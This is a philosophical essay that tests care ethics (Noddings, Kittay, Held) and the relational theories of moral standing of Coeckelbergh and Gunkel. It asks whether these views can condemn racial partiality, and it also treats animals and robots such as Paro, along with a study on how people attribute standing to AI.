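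Someone who receives another's need in this way feels that she must do something about it. When a mother hears her baby cry at night, this "I must" usually comes with "I want to". Noddings calls this natural caring and gives it no moral credit, since animals look after their young too. Ethical caring begins when the "I must" is faint or unwelcome, perhaps because the carer is tired or dislikes the person. She can draw on her memories of caring and of receiving care, and on her wish to remain someone who cares. Kant ranked acts done from duty above acts done from love, but Noddings thinks that ethical caring depends on natural caring and exists to keep it going.

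This partly answers a common worry. Biola University's recorded talk *Can an Ethics of Care Be Objective?* points out that nobody can require you to love me, so it seems nobody can require you to care about me either. Noddings agrees that nobody can demand the initial feeling, but she thinks a person has to act on it when it comes and try to summon it when it does not. On her view, a rescuer who feels nothing for a drowning person of another race therefore still has to help.

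The other person also contributes to the relation. For Noddings, caring is complete only when they receive it, as a baby does by wriggling happily in the bath or a student by getting on with his own work, but they need not repay it. She derives two criteria of obligation from this. A person has an absolute obligation where a relation exists or is possible now, and an obligation has higher priority the more the relation could grow, especially in the other's ability to respond.

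Her discussion of abortion shows how much obligation depends on relation. She thinks an early embryo has no sanctity of its own. A woman who is pregnant by a man she loves may confer sacredness on the embryo because it is already linked to people she loves. If her grown daughter is pregnant, miserable and unsure who the father is, the same woman sees no such link and attends to her daughter's suffering. The woman can therefore owe different things to two embryos with the same intrinsic properties. The obligation grows as the fetus becomes able to respond, and anyone who encounters a newborn must meet it with care, even if its mother feels nothing for it.

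### Circles, chains and distance

Noddings pictures each person at the centre of concentric circles. People care out of love for those in the inner circle, and more lightly for those further out, with the help of customary rules. Beyond these are people they have not met. Chains link some of them to the inner circles. Because of the people they already care for, a mother is prepared to care for the unknown man who will marry her daughter, and a teacher for future students. A stranger with no such link still has a claim when he appears. Noddings admits that a caring person dreads his arrival because she cannot know what he will ask of her, but holds that she must receive him as an individual.

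For Noddings, strangers who never turn up have a much weaker claim. "I am not obliged to care for starving children in Africa," she writes, because she could complete that caring only by abandoning people to whom she is already obliged. She may choose to help them, but she distrusts "caring about" because someone who sends five dollars to hungry children in Cambodia does not know whether it bought food, guns or a politician's new Cadillac. She would prefer that those nearest to the need respond first and, if they lack the means, ask the next circle of people, until perhaps someone asks her in person and she has to respond.

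Singer objected that an ethic based on reciprocity lets people escape their obligations to the distant poor and to future generations. Noddings accepted this limit on her ethic and defended it. She would base an argument about nuclear waste on the danger to beings now alive. She later softened her view of distant need, and *Starting at Home* (2002) gave "caring about" a larger role as a foundation for the sense of justice.

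The relay's serious weakness is that it depends on who talks to whom. In a segregated country, an appeal from a Black neighbourhood may pass through many people and still not reach white people who have no Black friends, even though nobody in the white neighbourhood has turned anyone away. Noddings even allows that thoughtful people may restrict their contacts to keep their caring from dwindling into talk, and a family that moved to an all-white suburb could give the same reason. Her ethic protects the person of another race in the water in front of the rescuer much better than the one whom segregation keeps out of sight.

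### The cat and the rat

Noddings thinks nobody may inflict pain without justification on any animal whose pain we can detect. Further duties depend on relation. She owes her cat milk and affection because she has taken it into her home. A needy stray at the back door also has a claim on her, through its link to her own cat. A rat has no such claim, and although she would not torture it, she would shoot it cleanly if she had the chance. Someone who has never kept a cat need not feel obliged to take in the stray, and she would not judge them for refusing.

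Noddings denies that this is speciesism. She argues that ethics grows out of human affection and that animals can respond to us only in the ways their species allows. But the example raises a problem about race. The stray is linked to her pet because both are cats. A white man who has only ever loved white people could likewise say that white strangers are linked to the people he loves because they are all white, and that he has no such link to anyone else.

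Noddings answers that nobody may refuse relation with a human being. People may decline relations with animals, but "by virtue of our mutual humanity" they are always in potential relation with one another. This completely rules out the racist's argument, but without appealing to anyone's history of care. The obligation comes either from shared humanity or from the ability to respond, which is a property of the individual. Noddings has therefore protected the stranger of another race by adding something to the bonds she began with.

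### The charge of parochialism

Critics soon argued that care ethics is parochial, and the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Care Ethics* counts this among the standard objections. In *Caring and Evil* (1990), Claudia Card argued that if all of ethics rests on caring, our relations with most people in the world become ethically insignificant, because we will never know them as individuals. She thought that treating remote people as insignificant in this way is part of what racism and xenophobia are. Her point holds even when no one is cruel, since a person can buy goods, vote and pollute in ways that harm people she will never meet, and on Noddings's account no encounter gives her an obligation to them.

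Noddings replied in *A Response* (1990) that chains extend caring beyond the people we know. She also answered the charge that her ethic would keep women in service to others, saying that caring is an attribute of relations and that she expects everyone, including men, to do it. The second answer is better than the first. Chains do extend caring, but they start from the people someone already loves, so they will tend to reproduce that person's existing pattern of inclusion and exclusion.

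The American political theorist Joan Tronto (1987) made a related criticism in *Beyond Gender Difference to a Theory of Care*. She pointed out that people care more for those who are emotionally, physically and culturally closer to them, so an ethic of care could become a defence of caring only for one's own family, group or nation. She added that if the aim is to preserve existing relationships, there is little basis for asking whether they are worth preserving. People are likely to favour their own relationships and similar ones, and hatred of difference can grow from such preferences.

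*Caring* contains such a case. A woman whom Noddings calls Ms. A was a graduate student in the late 1960s when Jim, the only Black student in her class, spoke of the injustice his people suffered and of going to the barricades. Ms. A was nearly in tears and thought he was right. But she realised that she could never use violence against her bigoted father or her Aunt Phoebe, who claimed she would die if a Black person touched her. Her father had shared her delight in a new bicycle, and Aunt Phoebe had stayed up half the night altering a dress for her. If it came to fighting, Ms. A would stand with them and try to bring peace. If she found Jim in her sights, she would "pass on to some other target".

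Aunt Phoebe attends closely to her niece and goes to trouble for her, as Noddings says a caring person does. Phoebe's racism does not make that relationship a sham. Noddings acknowledges such cases when she mentions people who love their families, tribes or nations and tear the heads off their enemies. She also has Ms. A answer the obvious objection. If her relatives attacked Jim, Ms. A would protect him, with as little harm to them as possible, because the person under threat comes first. But Ms. A insists that they would never do this, and Noddings regards her trust as well founded because it rests on years of living together.

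This reply gives Jim some protection, but Ms. A's evidence is how her relatives treat *her*. A kind aunt may be harsh to people she despises, and Aunt Phoebe has already said what she thinks of them. Ms. A also ignores the violence that had long kept segregation in place, which was the reason for Jim's despair, when she asks who would start the violence. The "other target" is presumably another of Jim's allies, whom she would shoot instead of Jim only because she has not met him.

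Care can also express racism towards the people who receive it. Uma Narayan (1995), in *Colonialism and Its Others*, argued that colonial rulers justified their power by describing it as care for people who could not look after themselves. Such a ruler would say he was extending care to strangers, so widening the circle of care is not enough, and it also matters whether the carer listens. Noddings can make this point within her own theory, because someone who projects needs onto others is not engrossed in them.

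### Correcting care from within and from outside

Another part of Noddings's theory can be used against partiality. Ms. A's son asks whether he may steal something from a shop to please his mother. She replies that when he turns to another person as a means of pleasing her, he has to meet that person with care too. This reply comes from care itself, and it also applies to a father who wants to get his son a job by having a better candidate of another race turned away. But it applies only once the father has encountered the other candidate, and it does not determine how much weight he should give to the candidate and to his son.

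Tronto, in *Moral Boundaries* (1993), approaches the problem through politics. In the preface she recalls wondering how her fellow citizens could go along with injustice in a society structured by racism and sexism. She treats care as all the work of maintaining the world people live in, and asks who does this work and who benefits. Gender, class and race largely determine both, and people with power can often ignore the needs others meet for them. So she holds people responsible for how their society distributes care, whether or not they have met those who go without it.

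Care ethics can supply part of this correction itself. Suppose that a Black nursemaid spends her days with a white family's children while her own are left alone. Anyone who attends to the children will notice that hers need someone. But if their grandmother looks after them well, no child lacks care, and it is still unfair that Black women do most of the work while white families get most of the benefit. That complaint rests on equality. Tronto accepts this, and says that the only remedy for parochialism is to connect care to a theory of justice and make it thoroughly democratic.

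In *The Ethics of Care* (2006), Virginia Held also combines the two. She gives care priority among family and friends, and justice priority in law and much of public life, though each has some place everywhere. For example, a mother may give her own child extra help with homework, but as an examiner she must mark all the children by the same standard. Held regards care as the more basic value because people can care for one another without justice, but nobody survives to demand justice without having been cared for. She also thinks that people respect one another's rights only if they care at least a little about one another as fellow members of a community.

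Held may be right about this and still need a separate principle of equality. Care may explain why people are alive and why they are willing to respect rights, but it does not follow that everyone's rights are equal. Members of a racist society may care about one another enough to respect the rights of every white person. When Held condemns them, she relies on justice. This is a good reason to accept her division of labour, but it also means care alone does not answer the arbitrariness objection.

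Michael Slote (2007), in *The Ethics of Care and Empathy*, tried to explain obligations to strangers through empathy alone. In his view, an act is wrong if it expresses a lack of fully developed empathic concern for others. Someone who ignores a distant famine shows such a lack, so distance does not cancel the obligation to help. But even fully developed empathy is stronger towards people we can see and people close to us. Slote uses this to explain why it is worse to walk past a drowning child than to neglect a child overseas, and why parents may do more for their own children.

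But empathy is also stronger towards people who seem similar, a bias described by the psychologist Martin Hoffman, on whose work Slote draws. If a white rescuer in the race case feels more for the white stranger, Slote has to say whether that difference belongs to fully developed empathy. If it does, the preference is permissible. If it does not, he has to explain why bias towards one's own race is a defect of development and bias towards one's own child is not. He could appeal to evidence that racial bias fades with contact and education, while parents' love for their children does not. This would distinguish the two without appealing to anything outside care. But if racial bias had proved impossible to remove, few people would conclude that it was innocent, so people must be judging it by some other standard.

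Josephine Donovan's essay *Attention to Suffering* (1996) extends care to animals, and *The Affective Turn in Animal Ethics* (Acampora, 2023) sets out her argument. Singer and Regan wanted to base the case for animals on reason, and Singer stressed that he was no animal lover. Donovan replies that sympathy is partly intellectual, because it involves working out how things are for another creature, so people can learn to do it better. She takes from Simone Weil the idea of attentive love, which means asking the other, "What are you going through?" She also cites Brian Luke's view that sympathy for animals comes first and that our culture teaches us to suppress it so that laboratories and factory farms can continue.

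If Luke is right, care does not need a principle of equality to grow; people only have to stop suppressing it. The same could be said of race, since slave-owners and colonists had strong reasons not to ask what their victims were going through. Weil's question is also a good corrective because it does not depend on similarity. *Care Ethics, Caregiving and Global Caring* describes this attention as non-selective. It adds that people cannot really empty their souls, as Weil put it, but they can set their own projects aside and listen.

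But nobody can attend to everyone, and Weil's question leaves open whom to ask. Acampora reports that one of Donovan's sources, John Fisher, thinks sympathy determines who is subject to justice. If so, justice does not cover people who attract no sympathy. Another source, Philip Mercer, holds that the object of sympathy must be sentient. If Donovan says that every sentient being *deserves* our attention, whether or not it gets it, she can answer the racist, but she agrees with Singer about who counts. Care would then be how people come to recognise a claim that the other being already had.

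### Some mother's child

The American philosopher Eva Feder Kittay has a more ambitious argument, which is meant to reach equality through caring relations. Her daughter Sesha has severe cognitive disabilities and has needed constant care all her life. In *Love's Labor* (1999), Kittay takes up a remark of her mother's, who would serve the family's dinner and then sit down to eat, saying that she was a mother's child too. Kittay finds in this a claim to equality that does not depend on reason or independence. We can set out her argument as follows:

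1. Every human being is some mother's child, in the sense that each has survived because someone did the work of mothering. (The person who does it need not be a woman or a biological parent.)
2. Someone who does this work treats the child's welfare as important for the child's sake, and she cannot succeed unless other people treat the child as worth caring for.
3. So nobody can fully respect a caring relation without regard for the person who receives the care.
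4. Everyone ought to respect caring relations of this kind, whoever the parties are.
5. So everyone owes regard to every human being.

The conclusion covers people of any race and any degree of disability. It also covers carers, each of whom is also some mother's child and needs support while looking after others. It binds everyone, including people who have no relation to the person concerned, as a claim about moral standing must.

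Horta's orphaned baby is a problem for premise 1. An infant abandoned at birth has had almost no mothering, but it would be absurd to conclude that the infant counts for less. Kittay could reply that the infant is *entitled* to a mother's care because it will die without that care. This is plausible, but it implies that the infant's need gives it a claim before anyone has cared for it.

Premises 2 and 3 raise the question of whose sake the regard is for. Suppose I treat Sesha well only because hurting her would hurt her mother. Then I am respecting Kittay, and if she and everyone else who loved Sesha died, I would have no reason left to treat Sesha well. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Cognitive Disability and Moral Status* describes such accounts as giving standing by "courtesy" or by "proxy". Kittay wants more than courtesy. A mother who looks after her daughter believes her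 daughter matters, and someone who supports her while privately thinking she is wrong is humouring her rather than respecting what she is doing.

This shows what respect for the mother's work would involve, but not that she is right about her daughter. People have lavished care on dolls, but we owe the dolls no regard. The obvious difference is that Sesha can enjoy music and suffer pain, and a doll cannot. If Kittay accepts that explanation, her argument again relies on a property Sesha has. She might instead say that only someone who can receive care can be in a caring relation, which is close to Noddings's requirement that the other person complete the relation.

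Premise 4 extends the argument from one's own child to every child. A mother could value her relation to her child simply because the child is *hers*, a reason that does not apply to anyone else's child. But she also asks other people to treat her child well, and "he is mine" gives them no reason to, since he is not theirs. She needs a reason they can share, such as that he is a child who needs care and that someone is devoted to giving it. The same is true of every other child, so she cannot consistently offer this reason to others and ignore it when it applies to their children.

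This is a strong argument against many actual racists. Slaveholding families in the American South used enslaved women to nurse their children, and some sold those women's own children away from them. They relied on a Black woman's capacity to mother but gave no weight to her relation to her own child. But a racist might ask for regard only from other white people, on the ground that his child is white, and take no help from anyone else. He would then be consistent in valuing caring relations only within his race. To answer him, Kittay has to say that race makes no difference to whether a caring relation deserves respect. I think this is true, but it is a principle of equality, applied to relations instead of individuals. Kittay's argument still has force, because it shows what to treat equally and why disabled people are included, but it does not derive equality from care alone.

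### Family feeling or racism?

Premise 1 is only about human beings, yet a calf is also some mother's child, and the cow looks after it. Kittay therefore needs a reason for stopping at the human species, and this is where she and McMahan disagree most sharply. McMahan argued in *The Ethics of Killing* (2002) that species membership gives us no reason to rank a human being above an animal with similar psychological capacities. He thought belonging to the same species was merely a biological relation, much like belonging to the same race. Kittay answered in *At the Margins of Moral Personhood* (2005) that belonging to the same species should instead be compared to belonging to the same family.

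Kittay's reason is that nobody earns a place in a family by having certain capacities. Sesha is a daughter and a sister, and she would still be both if another child surpassed her in every ability. Social practices define such positions and the duties that go with them. Kittay thinks that being human is a position of this sort, and her article ends with the words "we are all some mother's child". In her view, we become what we are because other people care for us, and these carers need the wider society to recognise the worth of those they look after.

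In *Our Fellow Creatures*, also from 2005, McMahan defended moral individualism, the view that how we should treat a being depends on its own characteristics, not on those of its group. He can grant that Kittay's tie to her daughter Sesha gives Kittay powerful reasons and gives strangers reason to respect her love, but in his view the tie cannot give Sesha moral standing.

Kittay and McMahan also disagree about whether any human being has a "radical cognitive disability", the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's term for a disability that prevents a person from developing such attributes as self-consciousness or practical rationality. Kittay argued in 2005 that there is no reason to assume that anyone is disabled to this degree. McMahan replied in 2009 that some people very probably are, because the brain develops continuously and its development can stop before these capacities appear.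 Even if he is right, it is very hard to tell whether a particular person lacks them, especially someone who does not speak. That is a good reason for caution in practice, but it does not settle whether a person who did lack them would have full moral status.

Kittay is right that family membership does not depend on talent, and comparing humanity to a family captures why many people find it repellent to rank disabled people by ability. But most people are strangers to one another and have never shared a home or looked after each other, so the resemblance is loose. Racists have also described their race as a family, with common ancestors and a duty to stick together, and their comparison is no worse than hers in its appeal to ancestry.

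The racist's family excludes people who were cared for as children just as its members were, and whose parents have the same need for others' regard. Kittay's family includes all of these people because her reason for inclusion is the care that human beings need and receive, and race has no bearing on that. McMahan's comparison with racism therefore has little force for relations among human beings, but it retains some force on behalf of animals. Many animals need their mothers' care, and some of them have richer mental lives than the human beings the dispute is about.

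On Kittay's argument, the rescuer in the race case owes regard to both strangers because each is some mother's child. In the kin case, he may still save his own child, as other parents may save theirs. A racial partisan could accept all of this and claim that everyone, white or Black, may likewise save members of their own race. Kittay's argument does not refute the partisan, because it establishes what every human being is owed, and he claims permission to give members of his own race more than that.

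## Coeckelbergh and Gunkel: responding to others before classifying them

Mark Coeckelbergh and David Gunkel think that morality starts when another being confronts us and we have to respond somehow. We classify that being later, and the classification often serves to justify what we have already done. Kittay's racial partisan, by contrast, first notices a person's race and then decides how much to do for them. Coeckelbergh and Gunkel had both written about the moral standing of machines before they turned to animals in *Facing Animals* in 2014, and they restated their position in 2025 as a general approach to moral standing.

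Coeckelbergh and Gunkel doubt that anyone can settle which property gives a being moral standing, or verify that another being has it, and they object that people in power have used lists of properties to exclude others. They claim that in practice we respond to a being first and find its properties afterwards. They conclude that we should ask how we respond to a being, and what makes us respond that way, instead of asking what it is.

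### Doubts about properties

In *The Moral Standing of Machines*, Coeckelbergh (2013) doubts both premises of the properties approach. To know that a property gives a being standing, we would need something like a "Book of Values". To know that a particular being has the property, we would need to observe its inner states, but we can observe only its body and behaviour. *Facing Animals* gives the example of a lobster that makes a sound when a cook boils it alive. The sound may express pain or be a reflex, and scientists disagree about how complex a nervous system must be before an animal can suffer.

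Coeckelbergh and Gunkel also object that Singer and Regan start from human beings. In their view, this approach looks for suffering in animals because suffering is bad for us, so an animal counts only as far as it resembles us. They add that the search is not morally neutral, because someone who decides that lobsters cannot suffer also decides what cooks may do to them. They take this point from the French philosopher Jacques Derrida, who thought it matters a great deal whether we call a being "who" or "what".

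These doubts do not show that properties are irrelevant. People argue about whether lobsters feel pain because they think the answer matters. An anaesthetist who is unsure whether a patient can still feel the knife gives another dose rather than concluding that pain is unimportant. Gunkel and Coeckelbergh mention a recent opponent, Jeff Sebo, who reasons this way about AI and would treat even a high probability of sentience as grounds for moral standing. Researchers can evidently study such questions without certainty. *Alignment Is Not Enough* (2026), which itself proposes a relational framework, describes a 2023 project in which neuroscientists and philosophers compared AI systems with indicators drawn from theories of consciousness. They found no system that met the criteria but thought that some future ones might.

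Coeckelbergh came close to conceding this. The philosopher Steve Torrance had pointed out to him that the demand for certainty comes from Descartes, whose way of thinking Coeckelbergh wanted to leave behind. Coeckelbergh agreed, asked why anyone should strive for absolute certainty, and proposed that people who deal with a being already have some knowledge of it, much of it hard to put into words. This is plausible, but a woman who can tell from living with her dog that it is in pain knows something about the dog's properties. Everyday acquaintance therefore answers the doubt about other minds instead of making the question obsolete. The doubt about which property matters is harder to answer, but it also applies to relations, since no authoritative list of values tells us that companionship matters. Coeckelbergh warns that "relations" could become one more dogma.

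*Facing Animals* illustrates the history of exclusion with a story from Aldo Leopold. When Odysseus came home from Troy, he hanged a dozen slave girls on one rope because he suspected them of misbehaviour. They were his property, so his society saw no question of right or wrong in hanging them. Coeckelbergh and Gunkel infer that an earlier decision about what someone is can license any treatment of them. But the girls lacked protection because of their position in the household, which was a relation, and not because Odysseus had found that they could not reason or suffer. The story therefore counts against relational accounts at least as much as against the properties approach.

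### Levinas and the face

The positive part of the view comes from the French philosopher Emmanuel Levinas (1906–1995). Levinas held that ethics is "first philosophy", whereas philosophers have usually asked first what exists and how we know it, and then applied the answers to ethics. In his account, meeting another person interrupts someone's absorption in her own concerns and makes her responsible before she has agreed to anything. He calls the person she meets "the other" and that person's appeal to her "the face". The responsibility is one-sided, so she has it whether or not the other can do anything for her in return.

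Levinas also differs from properties theorists on the problem of other minds, which is that we never fully know what another person is thinking or feeling. Properties theorists must treat this as an obstacle, because they make moral standing depend on facts that are partly hidden. Levinas thinks this makes ethics possible, because a person I could completely understand and predict would no longer be other than me.

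This gives a drowning person of another race a strong claim that does not depend on the rescuer's affection or on a chain of acquaintances like the one Noddings needed. A rescuer who first checked the swimmer's race would already have failed to respond. The race case is harder because two people are drowning. Both appeal to the rescuer, and because the appeal comes before any comparison, it gives him no basis for choosing between them. Levinas thought that the presence of a third person forces us to compare claims, and that justice starts there. A racial partisan could accept the whole account of the face and say that race matters only when claims are compared. The kin case has the same gap, because the rescuer's own child and a stranger's child make the same kind of appeal.

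Levinas had human beings in mind, and he was uncertain whether an animal such as a snake could have a face. Derrida objected that Levinas still saw animals as Descartes had, as machines without speech. Derrida had written about standing naked in his bathroom while his cat looked at him, and he insisted that he meant a real cat, not a symbol of all cats. The American scholar Donna Haraway complained that he still wrote mainly about his own embarrassment. She accepted that he may have known how to greet his cat in the morning, but said that his published philosophy left this knowledge out.

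Coeckelbergh and Gunkel drop the restriction to humans. They follow Matthew Calarco, who argued that since we do not know where the face begins and ends, we should stay open to the possibility that anything might take on a face. They ask under what conditions a particular animal can take on a face for us, and warn against asking whether animals *have* faces, because that would turn the face into another property to look for.

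### Two accounts of how others come to matter

Gunkel stays closer to Levinas. In a series of books ending with *Person, Thing, Robot* (2023), he tries to take apart the division of everything into persons and things, on which Western law and morality rely. He thinks the idea of a machine has been especially important in maintaining this division. Descartes compared animals to clocks, and anyone who accepted the comparison had no reason to consider how animals fared. Gunkel therefore sees calling something "just a machine" as a way of excluding it before anyone has met it. He would settle a robot's standing by looking at its role in human society.

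Coeckelbergh is more concerned with how people come to ascribe standing to anything than with whether machines have it. His question is transcendental in Kant's sense, because it asks what must already be in place for a being to appear to us as one that matters. His answer includes language, social relations, technology, places and religious traditions. He calls these together a "form of life", a term he borrows from Ludwig Wittgenstein. Unlike Levinas, he allows that the other may not be human. He also differs from Levinas in denying that a meeting between "I" and "you" explains enough, because before they meet, a culture has already shaped what each can see in the other.

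*Facing Animals* has many examples of such conditions. Farming families often forbid their children to name animals that will be slaughtered, since it is hard to eat an animal one has named. English speakers call a pig's meat "pork", which separates the food from the animal. In the concentration camps, the Nazis replaced Jewish prisoners' names with numbers, which made it easier to abuse and kill them. Buildings also affect how people relate to animals. A dog lives in the house with people, but a pig on an industrial farm lives among so many others that a worker has little chance of getting to know it.

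This part of the theory is the most useful for thinking about race. Noddings could not say what had gone wrong when segregation kept an appeal for help from reaching white people. Coeckelbergh's account at least explains how this happens. Those who decide where people live, what others call them and whom they meet can prevent some people from ever being seen by others as people who matter.

More recently Coeckelbergh has argued that declarations help to create moral status. He draws on the idea that some utterances do things as well as describe them, as when an official marries two people by pronouncing them married. According to Gunkel and Coeckelbergh, we perform moral status by what we say, as well as finding it in the world. *Facing Animals* had already discussed the Indian government's declaration that dolphins are "non-human persons". Coeckelbergh and Gunkel describe a long history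 in which people watched dolphins, worked with them and named them, until dolphins gradually took on a face, rather than defending the declaration with research on dolphins' intelligence. On their account the declaration both acknowledges that history and changes the dolphins' standing.

A government can create a legal status by declaring it, but moral standing seems different. Most people would say that a trainer who beat a dolphin the day before the declaration wronged it just as much as if he had beaten it the day after. Coeckelbergh could answer that the dolphin already had standing because people's dealings with dolphins had been changing for decades. But that would not explain how a crew wronged a dolphin by torturing it for fun long before those decades began. Most of us think that such treatment had always wronged dolphins and that people learned this later. Coeckelbergh explains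 very well how the standing that people ascribe to dolphins changes, but he has not shown that the standing itself changes with it.

### A pig, a cat and a robot seal

Many people say that an animal's capacities determine how we should treat it, yet they live with dogs and eat pigs, which can suffer just as dogs can. Singer would call this inconsistent and tell them to change their diet. Coeckelbergh and Gunkel want to understand the practice before they judge it. They attribute it to the names, buildings and machinery that bring dogs close to us and keep pigs at a distance, and they suggest that we look for ways to let animals appear to us differently. They say explicitly that they are not claiming farmers should have more personal relations with their animals. They explain the difference in treatment better than Singer, who mostly has to attribute it to prejudice. But Singer can say what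 is wrong with how we treat the pig, which is that it suffers as much as a dog would in its place.

Coeckelbergh applies the same approach to robots. He discusses Paro, a robot that looks like a baby seal and keeps elderly people company, and Pleo, a toy dinosaur. People stroke these robots, talk to them and take care not to drop them, although they know that they are machines. A properties theorist has to say that this behaviour is confused, or at best a game. Coeckelbergh thinks that the description "mere machine" has no automatic priority over the way a robot appears to someone who lives with it. If a woman in a nursing home has become very attached to her Paro, he would rather discuss that relation than the robot's moral standing. He doubts that robots can ever be others in Levinas's full sense, because they are not vulnerable as we are and cannot share our bread, which is what the word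 "companion" originally meant. But he sees room for moral experiences in which a robot appears as more than a mere machine and less than a full other.

This is a humane way to think about the woman, and it would be unkind of the staff to throw her Paro away, but it may not tell us anything about Paro's standing. Suppose she lives at home with a Paro and a cat, is equally fond of both, and has to go into hospital. Her neighbour promises to look after them and forgets. Paro's battery runs down and the cat starves. The neighbour has let the woman down twice, but he has also wronged the cat, and he has not wronged Paro. Her attachment can't explain the difference, because she was equally attached to both. Coeckelbergh could rightly say that a starving cat appeals to us in a way that a flat battery does not, but the obvious reason is that the cat can be hungry.

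Lima, Zhunis and colleagues (2021), in *On the Social-Relational Moral Standing of AI*, interpret Coeckelbergh as making the weaker claim that robots have indirect standing based on their value to human beings, for example when a user feels attachment and empathy towards one. The cat and Paro would then present no difficulty, because only the cat would matter for its own sake. But this indirect standing resembles the standing "by courtesy" that Kittay rejected for her daughter. It protects a robot as long as somebody cares about it, and it is not moral standing in the usual sense.

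### Do people respond first?

The claim that we respond to a being first and find its properties afterwards is partly about psychology, so experiments can test it. Lima and colleagues asked whether interacting with an AI system's art changes the moral standing people ascribe to the system. They chose art because people make and value it together. They reasoned that if anything about such a system could serve as its "face", it would be the pictures it makes.

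The researchers used a program trained on more than 81,000 paintings and selected ten of its pictures that an earlier group of 45 people had found hardest to identify as human-made or machine-made. In the first study, based on Gunkel's version of the theory, 140 people put a price on each picture and answered questions about the system's mind. Some saw the pictures first, and others answered the questions first. The questions measured agency, such as intelligence, and experience, such as the capacity for happiness, on a scale from 0 to 4. Seeing the pictures first made no significant difference to either. Agency scores averaged 1.74 among people who saw the pictures first and 1.97 among the others, while experience scores averaged 0.42 and 0.25. People who saw the pictures first rated the system slightly higher on its ability to create and experience art, but this effect disappeared once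 the researchers controlled for how highly each person valued the pictures.

The second study, with 263 people, tested Coeckelbergh's idea that a machine's standing depends on how others value it. After pricing each picture, participants saw what other people had supposedly offered. Depending on their group, the figure was the true median, a third of it or three times as much. Participants also said how far they agreed that the system deserves protection, can have rights or is more than just a tool. Their agreement averaged 1.17 out of 4 and did not differ significantly between the groups. People who saw the inflated prices ascribed less agency to the system (1.31) than people who had answered the questions before seeing any pictures (1.86). This was the only significant effect of the inflated prices, and it was the opposite of what the theory would suggest.

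Unexpectedly, people in the first study who had to think about the system's mind before seeing its pictures valued them at about $2,150 on average, compared with about $3,240 among people who saw the pictures first. So thinking about properties affected the response, with no measurable effect in the other direction. Lima and colleagues, whose article Gunkel edited for the journal, conclude that the two approaches may be intertwined.

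I would not put much weight on the negative findings. Pricing ten pictures on a screen is a very limited encounter, as the researchers recognise, and nothing like living with Paro for a year. The first study had enough participants to detect a medium-sized effect but could easily have missed a small one. *Alignment Is Not Enough* cites other research as a sign that the public already judges the moral status of AI by relational and behavioural cues, not by verified consciousness. This need not support Gunkel, because behaviour is also our usual evidence of consciousness, and people who rely on it may be trying to judge whether the AI has a mind.

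### The return of the properties

Even if people respond to others before classifying them, it does not follow that their responses are justified. Suppose a walker sees an arm in a river and jumps in without thinking, only to find a shop-window dummy. She was right to jump, but she has no reason to continue the rescue and does not wrong the dummy by letting it sink. Another walker takes a drowning man for a dummy and walks on. His response also came first, but it was mistaken because there was a man in the water. In both cases, what was in the water determines which response was appropriate, even though this came to light only after the walker responded.

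Sven Nyholm makes this objection in *Humans and Robots* (2020), which Gunkel and Coeckelbergh quote. He grants that Gunkel is probably right that we do not normally list someone's non-moral properties and then work out how to treat them. But he thinks properties still matter, and that mental properties in particular help to determine which treatment is appropriate.

Sætra (2021), in *Challenging the Neo-Anthropocentric Relational Approach to Robot Rights*, argues that relationalism is a camouflaged properties approach. Abootaleb Safdari (2025), who favours a relational view himself, calls Coeckelbergh's version "superficial" and says it risks slipping back into the approach it was meant to replace. Safdari thinks Coeckelbergh has not moved far enough from properties, whereas Sætra doubts that a relational approach can avoid them at all.

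Gunkel and Coeckelbergh reply that they never meant to do without properties. They hold that we have access only to how a thing appears to us within a relation, not to the thing as it is in itself, and that its properties are part of that appearance. The morally significant properties, in their view, result from earlier decisions about whom to treat as significant. They then reverse Sætra's charge and suggest that the properties approach has always been relationalism in camouflage.

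This is a fair answer to Sætra about causes. People do find rationality and feeling more readily in those they already respect, and slaveholders were slow to find them in the people they enslaved. It is a much weaker answer to Nyholm, because a dog with a broken leg is in pain even if nobody has ever had any relation with it. Our relations may explain why we notice the pain or think it matters, but they do not produce it. Saying that we know only appearances does not help either, because one appearance can correct another. The walker in the river corrected her first impression by swimming closer, without needing to see the dummy as it is in itself.

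Coeckelbergh and Gunkel also say their view reverses the usual derivation of "ought" from "is". But the properties approach does not make the mistake Hume warned against, which is to derive a moral conclusion from facts alone. Its first premise, that a certain property is enough for moral standing, is already a moral claim. One can still dispute that premise, as Coeckelbergh does.

Sætra's other main objection is that Coeckelbergh and Gunkel's approach is human-centred. He distinguishes the view that only human beings matter, or that they matter far more than anything else, from the view that other things matter because human beings value them. Coeckelbergh and Gunkel clearly reject the first view, but Sætra thinks they end up with something like the second, because a robot's standing depends on how people relate to it. This is awkward for them, since they criticised Singer and Regan for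 using human beings as the standard for judging everything else. Gunkel can partly defend himself by appealing to Levinas, who holds that the other makes a demand on us that we did not choose. Coeckelbergh has less of a defence, particularly now that he thinks human declarations help create moral status.

### Piekarski's hard problem

In 2016 the philosopher Michal Piekarski published a comment on *Facing Animals*. He agreed that we should ask under what conditions a being can become a moral subject, but he thought the paper switched to a different question halfway through. *Facing Animals* begins with what he called the hard problem of animal ethics, which is how an animal can be the kind of being to which morality applies. By the end it describes farms, names and technology. In his view such descriptions can help with the easy problem of what animals and people have in common, but not with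 the hard one.

His own explanation is that human ethics is an ethics of speaking beings. We protect those close to us, and speech brings others close. He imagines a duck that flies up to a hunter and begs him not to shoot. If animals began to talk like this, he thinks, our views on hunting, meat and experiments would change at once. Since they will not, he proposes an "ethics of commitment", in which we respect an animal, whatever kind of being it is, because we are committed to being good people.

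Coeckelbergh and Gunkel answered that Piekarski had misread them. They were studying how animals come to appear to us as they do, not collecting facts about animals, and they count farms and slaughterhouses among the conditions that shape this. By language they meant the power to name others, not the ability to speak. This power brings a dog close and keeps a pig far away. They thought Piekarski had made speech an essential property of human beings and so returned to the approach all three wanted to leave. They also rejected his ethics of commitment as what Levinas called an "ethics of the Same", because it begins with my commitment to myself. In their view, the other's challenge comes first and disturbs that commitment.

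They are right about the ethics of commitment. If I spare the duck because I want to be a better person, my reason is the wrong one, or at least not the main one. The history of slavery also counts against Piekarski's explanation. Enslaved people could speak, often in their owners' own language, and many pleaded not to be sold away from their children. Their words did not have the effect that he expects the duck's words to have.

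Piekarski's complaint about the change of subject is harder to answer. *Facing Animals* explains how a pig might come to have a face for someone, but admits that this analysis does not by itself amount to a normative position. Levinas could say that the obligation is already there in the encounter. But if a farm worker looks at the pigs every day and feels no appeal, *Facing Animals* can only describe the conditions that have hidden it from him. Saying that those conditions hid the appeal, rather than failed to create it, requires that the pigs had a moral claim before anyone responded to them.

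## Can the relational approach condemn a society that excludes a race?

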